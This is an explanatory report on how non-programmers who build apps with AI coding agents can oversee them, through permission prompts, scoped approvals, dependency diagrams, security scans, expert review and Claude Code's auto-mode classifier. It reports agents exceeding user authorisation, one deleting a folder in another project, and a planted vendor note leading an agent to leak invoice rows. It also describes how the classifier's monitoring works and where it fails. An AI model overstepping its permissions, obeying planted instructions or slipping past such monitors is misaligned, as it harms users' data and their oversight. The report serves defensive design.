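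Operators can look through earlier versions of an app to find one without a visible fault. Lovable lets them open and explore an earlier version without changing the current one, and it marks the version that visitors see. A groomer can easily see which version still has a working booking form. Missing data is harder to trace because these versions don't contain the database as it was at the time. The groomer has to work out when the phone numbers disappeared to choose a point to restore them from, and the app may never have shown them on a page.

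## Safeguards that help the operator judge or judge in the operator's place

A backup can't take back an email to 1,240 customers or show that strangers can read the bookings table. In these cases, someone or something has to judge the agent's work. The operator could do it if the platform supplies better information than a line of SQL, or a second AI model or a person with technical training could do it instead.

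So far, companies have mostly relied on the operator or the model to judge an agent's actions. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 proposed systems for controlling what agents may do. In May and June 2026 they also tried five commercial products, none of them an app builder: Anthropic's Claude chatbot and Claude Cowork, OpenAI's Codex, and ChatGPT in its ordinary and agent modes. The products tended either to interrupt the user often or to let an AI model decide in ways the user could barely see or influence.

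ChatGPT's ordinary mode asked about every action that had a permission setting, and the researchers found no way to approve any of them in advance. Its agent mode, which works in a remote browser, had no permission settings for that browser and opened Gmail without asking. The Claude chatbot had a setting called "Needs approval", but it still created an email draft without asking. A user who chose that setting would reasonably expect to be asked before every such action.

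Michael and Roesner checked the 21 research proposals for three qualities: little work for the user, precisely defined rules, and enforcement by ordinary software instead of AI. None fully achieved all three. Only six clearly let people change or withdraw a permission later, whereas most of the commercial products did.

### Prompts that state the consequences

A prompt can describe an action accurately without revealing a danger created by an earlier step. Hossain and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the totals. Instructions planted in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice rows into `report.csv`. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The user has approved this auditor and the file name looks ordinary, so a prompt about this step alone gives the user no reason to refuse.

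Their alternative uses separate software to record what the agent actually did. The prompt shows the user's original restriction word for word, along with the exact file and recipient. It also shows the combined effect, in this case that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. The user can open the recorded steps behind that statement, but still has to decide whether the action breaks the restriction.

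A dog groomer could answer a prompt like this: "You said to send only names and email addresses to the newsletter service. This file also contains 1,240 phone numbers."

The experiment with 80 volunteers compared four versions of the prompt, with 20 people seeing each. In the table, the score is again the first percentage minus the second.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests refused | Safe requests refused | Score |
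|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 45.0% | 8.3% | 37 |
| The exact details as well | 56.7% | 10.0% | 47 |
| The original restriction and a full log as well | 67.5% | 12.5% | 55 |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 75.8% | 14.2% | 62 |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The benefit of stating the consequence is less certain. After statistical adjustment, people who saw the consequence stated approved 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe requests than people who saw the log, but the plausible range ran from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. They took a median of 33 seconds per decision, compared with 39 for people who saw the log. When the danger depended on several earlier steps, each group approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests.

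The tasks involved email, documents and purchasing, and the researchers did not report whether the volunteers could program. The consequence statements in the experiment were also correct, but in a separate test the software meant to produce them detected only 107 of 120 violations. Hossain and colleagues want a study with deliberately wrong statements, which seems essential for operators who can't read code. The groomer might hesitate over a line of SQL but would have little reason to doubt a clear sentence saying that no customer data will change.

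Software practitioners want similar information. Salerno and colleagues found that practitioners cared whether an action matched their request, whether they could undo it and whether they could work out afterwards what had happened.

### Approvals with limits

"Always allow" saves the operator from answering the same question again, but it often permits far more than the operator intended. Someone who lets an agent search a sales folder may also have let it search every other folder on the computer, because the permission covers every use of the search tool.

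ConLeash, which Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026), in *Options, Not Clicks*, introduced in May, attaches limits to each approval. It works with agents that reach files, email and other services through a common standard called the Model Context Protocol:

1. An AI model classifies each action by what it reads, where it sends data, how sensitive the data is, and whether it changes or deletes anything.
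2. Ordinary software compares the action with the user's earlier approvals. If it falls within one of them, it runs without a prompt.
3. If the action goes further, the user sees a choice of narrower and broader permissions, such as one folder or the whole project.
4. The user can also write rules in everyday language, such as never sending a tax form to anyone. ConLeash turns these into formal rules and blocks actions that break them, whatever else the user has allowed.

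Li and colleagues replayed 50 real sessions from six developers. Agents exceeded what the user had previously authorised 291 times, and ConLeash caught 278 of these cases.

The ConLeash user study had 16 participants, recruited through university department mailing lists and LinkedIn. Nine used AI agents daily, but the researchers did not report how many could program. Participants chose "Always allow" for 46.3% of decisions with ConLeash and 13.3% with an ordinary prompt. ConLeash's permissions were all limited, and they let 41.9% of the agent's actions run without another prompt. Fifteen participants preferred ConLeash and one had no preference.

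The study measured which permissions people gave and how they felt about them, so it can't show whether people refused more unwanted actions. Limits should help with one weakness of the standing rules in Yan's experiment, where a single rule covered everything from a necessary taxi to an airport lounge pass.

The everyday-language rules look especially useful for non-programmers. ConLeash correctly enforced 45 of the 48 that participants wrote. The three failures came from rules that were too vague, such as "don't touch my photos". A groomer might write the same rule, so a platform should ask which photos are meant and whether the agent may look at them. The choice of limits could also confuse non-programmers if the options are paths such as `/project/src/lib/*` and `/project/src/**` instead of clear phrases such as "this customer" and "all customers".

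### Showing how the app fits together

Operators may also judge changes better if they can see which parts of an app depend on each other. Vibe-GUIDE, a research prototype, shows a live diagram of the program beside the chat with the agent. Each box represents a part of the program and has a plain-language label, and the arrows between boxes are labeled with phrases such as "feeds into". A box blinks while the agent works on that part and stays highlighted after a change. In the groomer's app, such a diagram might show that the phone field feeds into the appointment reminders, which the groomer would want to know before removing the field.

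*Vibe-GUIDE* (Chou, Choudhuri and colleagues, 2026) tested the diagram with 16 people who had formal programming training or a software job, and at least two years' programming experience. Eight used the diagram and eight had only the chat. Everyone completed three changes to the same program and then answered questions about it.

| Median result | With the diagram | Chat only |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding of the features they had built, out of 16 | 6.0 | 5.5 |
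| Questions about how parts relate, out of 18 | 7.5 | 4.0 |
| Questions about where code is, out of 5 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Mental demand, from 0 to 6 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Trust in the agent, from 4 to 20 | 17 | 18 |

Overall understanding was about the same with and without the diagram. People with the diagram seemed to understand the relationships better but know less about where the code was, which would suit an operator who never opens the code. They also found the work slightly more mentally demanding and trusted the agent less. With eight people in each group, most of these differences could be due to chance.

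Despite lower trust, all eight participants with the diagram admitted accepting at least some changes without really checking them. This may have been reasonable because the tasks came with ready-made tests, but operators could also see a box turn blue and assume that nothing is wrong.

Operators using FlowCheck click on parts of their running app to build a rule for what it should do, such as "when I apply a promo code, the total should change". FlowCheck then uses ordinary software to trace whether the code follows the rule. In *FlowCheck*, Vir, Chilton and colleagues (2026) planted 30 faults in four small web apps. Given suitable rules, FlowCheck found all 30, while the best of three AI models asked to look for bugs found 26.

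FlowCheck suits non-programmers well in principle, because they know what a promo code should do. But the evaluation tested the software on planted faults and did not show whether untrained people would write the right rules. FlowCheck also depends on what someone thinks to click. No button in the app would reveal a missing access rule on the bookings table, and the groomer may not know that such a rule should exist.

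None of these studies specifically recruited non-programmers. Vibe-GUIDE excluded them, and the studies of ConLeash and consequence-based prompts did not report participants' programming background. Consequence-based prompts have the best evidence so far that they help people refuse the actions they should refuse.

### How auto mode reviews actions

In Claude Code's auto mode, a second AI model, called a classifier, judges the agent's actions in the user's place. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, interactive sessions in the terminal and in the code editor VS Code now start in auto mode. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) states that, as of 12 November, this applies on every plan, but the configuration for work under HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, starts in Manual mode.

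Anthropic explains the process:

1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, run without review. So do edits to files inside the project folder.
2. Shell commands, web requests, connected services and changes elsewhere on the computer go to the classifier.
3. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations, so that the agent can't talk the classifier into approving something. It also removes the results of earlier actions, which might contain planted instructions.
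4. The classifier first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, it reasons through the case before deciding.
5. After a block, the agent usually looks for a safer way or asks the user. Three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, return Claude Code to manual approval.

In tests published in March 2026, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone too far. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by agents working for Anthropic's staff. These results would give it a score of about 83, compared with 54 for the people in Yan's per-action group, though the actions were very different. Anthropic later tried the classifier on the dangerous commands it had shown to its 1,053 testers. The classifier blocked 89% of the commands, and the testers blocked 13.6%. The classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while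 testers blocked only six that the classifier had allowed.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of the manually approved sessions, 6.3% included a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. This comparison is weaker because users had chosen their own mode and may have been doing different work.

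All these figures come from the company that sells the product, and the set of 52 real cases is small. But the advantage over the testers is so large that it would probably remain even if the figures needed substantial correction. An operator who can't read commands is unlikely to do better than those testers.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but treated something the user had said as permission. Non-programmers may be especially exposed to this error because they often can't name the exact action they want. If the groomer types "clean up the old booking stuff", the classifier has to infer whether that includes last year's customers. Its instructions tell it to be cautious in such cases, and a vague request to clean up should not count as permission for a mass deletion.

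The edits that the classifier skips matter more when an app holds customers' data. Anthropic lets edits inside the project run without review because a programmer can inspect and reverse them later. But an agent can write a migration that creates the bookings table without an access rule, and saving that file is an edit inside the project. The classifier would normally review the step that applies the migration to a database, but it looks mainly for destructive or unauthorised steps, and creating a table that the groomer asked for is neither.

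### Consistency and opacity

A classifier isn't subject to fatigue. The block rate of Anthropic's classifier stayed flat through long sessions, while the testers' block rate fell. A classifier can also check the groomer's first app as thoroughly as it would a software company's.

The drawback of auto mode is that users can't easily find out why it allowed an action or adjust it to their own concerns. When Li and colleagues ran it on their 50 recorded sessions, it flagged only six of the 291 actions that went beyond the user's earlier permission. In one session, an agent working in one project deleted a folder in another, and auto mode approved the deletion as an ordinary local file operation. The test is harsh on auto mode, which assesses how dangerous an action is, not whether the user's earlier permission covers it. But a user might well have assumed that it did both.

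All 16 participants in a study by ConLeash's creators said they would trust ConLeash over auto mode if the two disagreed. Their answer deserves limited weight because they had used ConLeash for less than 40 minutes, they were answering its creators, and in the example of a disagreement, ConLeash asked the user for permission while auto mode approved the action.

The opacity of automated review is a smaller objection when the alternative is a prompt that shows raw SQL. The groomer can't see why a classifier allowed `DROP COLUMN phone`, but can't see what the command does either. Automated review does take away the groomer's chance to say that the salon needs those phone numbers on Saturdays, which the classifier can't take into account unless someone supplies that information. It is therefore a good replacement for the groomer's technical judgement, but not for decisions about the business.

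A blind spot in a shared classifier also affects everyone who relies on it, whereas a groomer's careless click affects only one salon. This is a reason to keep backups and restricted access even if the classifier makes far fewer errors on average than a person.

### When the second model is unsure

Many systems ask the user when automated review can't settle a case. For non-programmers, this can leave the hardest decisions to the person least able to make them. In Yan's experiment, people approved nearly half of the overreach that the model escalated to them, even though the prompts were in plain language. Claude Code has the same weakness when it returns to manual approval, because it does so just after the agent has repeatedly tried actions that the classifier flagged as dangerous.

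If a doubt concerns what the operator wants, the platform should ask. For example, "Do you still need customers' phone numbers?" is a good question for the groomer.

If the doubt is technical and there is a safer way to do the job, the platform should block the action and let the agent try the safer way. Hossain and colleagues tested blocking with two small AI models acting as agents. It reduced the number of runs in which the agents carried out forbidden actions from 52 and 58 out of 120 to 6 and 7, and each agent completed only four fewer of its 120 legitimate tasks. When the monitoring software had incomplete records, it blocked so many uncertain cases that only 76.7% of the legitimate tasks succeeded.

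Some technical doubts can't be avoided by choosing a safer option. For example, the groomer may need a new payment system that automated review won't approve. The platform should then pause that work and send it to someone with the relevant training, along with the proposed change and the reason it was blocked. Waiting a day for a developer is annoying, but work on the rest of the app can continue.

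### Security scans before publishing

App builders also check finished apps, which can reveal protections the agent left out. In Lovable, opening the publish dialog starts a Quick scan. The more thorough Deep scan runs only when someone starts it, according to Lovable's *Security view*. If an app that uses the built-in backend has unresolved critical problems, the user can either have the agent fix them or publish anyway, though workspace administrators can block publishing in such cases. Lovable says running a Deep scan never blocks publishing.

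Replit's *Project Security Center* describes a light check of the files the agent changes and another scan before publishing. A setting controls whether critical findings block publishing. Sticklight, a smaller app builder, has its AI explain each repair in plain language and ask for approval. According to Sticklight's *Security scanner*, critical problems never block publishing, and the dialog has a "Publish anyway" button.

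That button is another approval prompt. The groomer may not know whether "missing row-level security" is serious, and may have promised customers that the booking page would be ready that afternoon. But unlike a request to run SQL, this prompt has an obvious safe answer, which is to have the agent fix the problem and scan again. Platforms could make that the only option for people who haven't said they can judge the risk.

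Blocking would sometimes stop a safe app. For example, a scanner might flag a shop's product table as publicly readable when the products are meant to be public. The platform could settle that case by showing the owner the exposed columns and asking whether strangers should see them. If the columns included phone numbers, the groomer would know to answer no.

A clean scan result is only as useful as the scan's tests. Lovable's 2025 scan, for example, could pass an app whose access rule didn't work. A better scan would try to read the app's data as a stranger would.

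### Getting an expert to look

Companies with several builders can give this job to an administrator. Lovable's *Security center* shows which projects are public, how people log in to each one and which have critical problems. Lovable's *Security insights* helps workspace owners decide which projects to review first and, on Enterprise plans, identifies personal data. These tools help if someone at the company understands the findings. The groomer, who works alone, is also the administrator and could turn publish blocking off as easily as on.

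Outside testing can be cheap. Aikido, a security company, charges a launch price of $100 for a penetration test, a simulated attack, on a Lovable app. The operator gets plain-language instructions to paste into Lovable. AI agents do the testing, so it is another automated check rather than an expert's opinion. Before the test starts, Lovable asks the operator to acknowledge a warning about database changes, which gives a non-programmer another prompt to interpret.

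Operators can also have a person review their software. RaftLabs' *Free Vibe Coding Security Review* offers a manual check for exposed keys, fake login systems, missing access rules and similar faults. RaftLabs takes AI-built prototypes into production, so it has a commercial reason to find faults that need fixing. The going rate for a paid human review is hard to establish reliably.

A stricter approach would require a professional to approve any app that holds personal data before strangers can use it. The best argument for this is that the groomer's customers can't protect themselves, and a competent reviewer would know to look for a missing access rule.

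The requirement would also cover almost every small-business app, because even a simple booking form collects names and phone numbers. Many owners would give up or go back to a spreadsheet, which may be no safer. It makes more sense to require sign-off only for apps that handle medical records, children's data or anything else that could cause serious harm if it leaked. For ordinary contact details, a thorough automated test and a short expert check of the login, access rules and backups could be enough.

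Any sign-off would soon go out of date, since the agent might change the app an hour later. Lovable ties each scan result to a version of the code and marks findings from earlier versions. A platform could treat professional approval the same way and ask for a new one when the agent changes who can read the data, but the operator shouldn't have to pay for another review when the agent only changes the background colour.

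### A healthcare platform whose operator could not review the code

One operator has gone much further than most small businesses would. Ferris and Bonilla (2026), in *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software*, describe a woman without formal software training who used coding agents to build and run a healthcare practice's platform for note-taking, scheduling and payroll. They interviewed her in June and August 2026 and examined six months of project records.

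Checking every line was not realistic, so she controlled the work in other ways:

- The agents could use test data but had no access to production data.
- She approved or revised the agent's approach before it built a feature.
- A separate agent, which had not seen the original conversation, reviewed each change.
- She tried out changes in a private copy of the platform, and nothing reached the live version without her approval.
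- The agent reread a rulebook at the start of each session. She decided which lessons from past mistakes went into it.

For difficult decisions, she put the same question to models from several companies and compared their answers. She also had tests checked by recreating the fault they were meant to find. "I don't trust a test just because it passes," she said. This is a good habit for a non-programmer because it shows whether a test detects the fault without anyone having to read its code.

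The accumulated checks covered 69 (82%) of 84 items drawn from established security lists and US health-privacy rules, which is impressive for someone with no formal training. But an item counted as covered if a relevant check existed, so the figure doesn't show that the platform was secure or complied with the law.

Several checks failed in ways that were hard to notice. Some backup monitors confirmed that backup steps had run but not that anyone could restore the backup. An audit stopped running without raising an alarm. Another report left checks that returned no result out of its pass rate. In the worst incident, a monitor mistook a legitimate long-running job for a failure and repeatedly tried to repair it, which disrupted the practice's operations.

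The operator could judge a scheduling page by using it, but she depended on software to check whether a backup was good. Adding more AI reviewers did not remove that dependence. The reviewers also belonged to the same model family as the agent that wrote the code, so they may have missed the same errors.

The study covers one person on one platform, with no comparison case. The operator also helped create the process under study, which Ferris and Bonilla acknowledge may have made the account too favourable. Still, the case shows that an untrained person can exercise real control without reading code. It also suggests that this takes a lot of work, since she ended up managing tests, audits, permissions and a team of AI reviewers. A groomer with eight dogs booked for the day is unlikely to do the same unless the platform does most of that work for them.

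### Dividing the decisions for one booking app

The table suggests how a platform could divide the decisions for the groomer's app, which stores 1,240 customers' names, phone numbers and appointments.

| Action | Treatment | In practice |
|---|---|---|
| Emptying a live table, deleting backups or turning off access rules | Forbid | The software refuses, and the agent has to find a way that keeps the data |
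| Redesigning pages, using made-up data, backing up before publishing | Automate | No prompt |
| Running shell commands or installing outside software | Automate, with a second model reviewing | The agent tries another way if the model objects |
| Opening the app to the public | Ask | "Anyone on the internet will be able to open this. Is that what you want?" |
| Contacting customers | Ask | "Send this reminder to 1,240 people now?" |
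| Removing old bookings | Ask, and keep a copy | "Remove 3,100 bookings from before 2024? You can get them back for 30 days." |
| Launching with real customer data, or changing logins, payments or access rules | Refer to an expert | The expert tries to see one customer's data as another customer and as a stranger |

Software has to block the forbidden actions, because typing "never delete bookings" into the chat or a file of instructions may not be enough. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) compares security rules that people wrote for Claude Code with its built-in controls. An automated count matched only 16.6% of the rules to a control, and human checking suggested that the true share was well below that. Some rules, such as never saving secrets in shared code, are hard to turn into a setting because they depend on meaning. "Never empty this table" is much easier to enforce. Claude Code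 applies deny rules in every mode, including the one that otherwise allows everything.

Suppose the groomer wants to charge a deposit because people keep missing appointments. The agent builds the feature with made-up customers and test payments, and a second model reviews its commands. The platform asks the groomer how much to charge, whether regular customers have to pay too, and what happens if a dog is ill. The groomer can answer these questions without technical knowledge. Before the first real payment, a developer checks that customers can't change the price and that nobody can look up anyone else's payments. The groomer then decides when to publish.

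Over a year, the groomer might answer a few dozen questions and need an expert two or three times. At its current price, Aikido's automated test would cost $300 for a launch and two later changes, and a human reviewer would cost extra. If that is too much, the groomer can reduce what needs reviewing by taking deposits at the salon and keeping only first names and appointment times in the app. Phone numbers can stay in the salon's address book.
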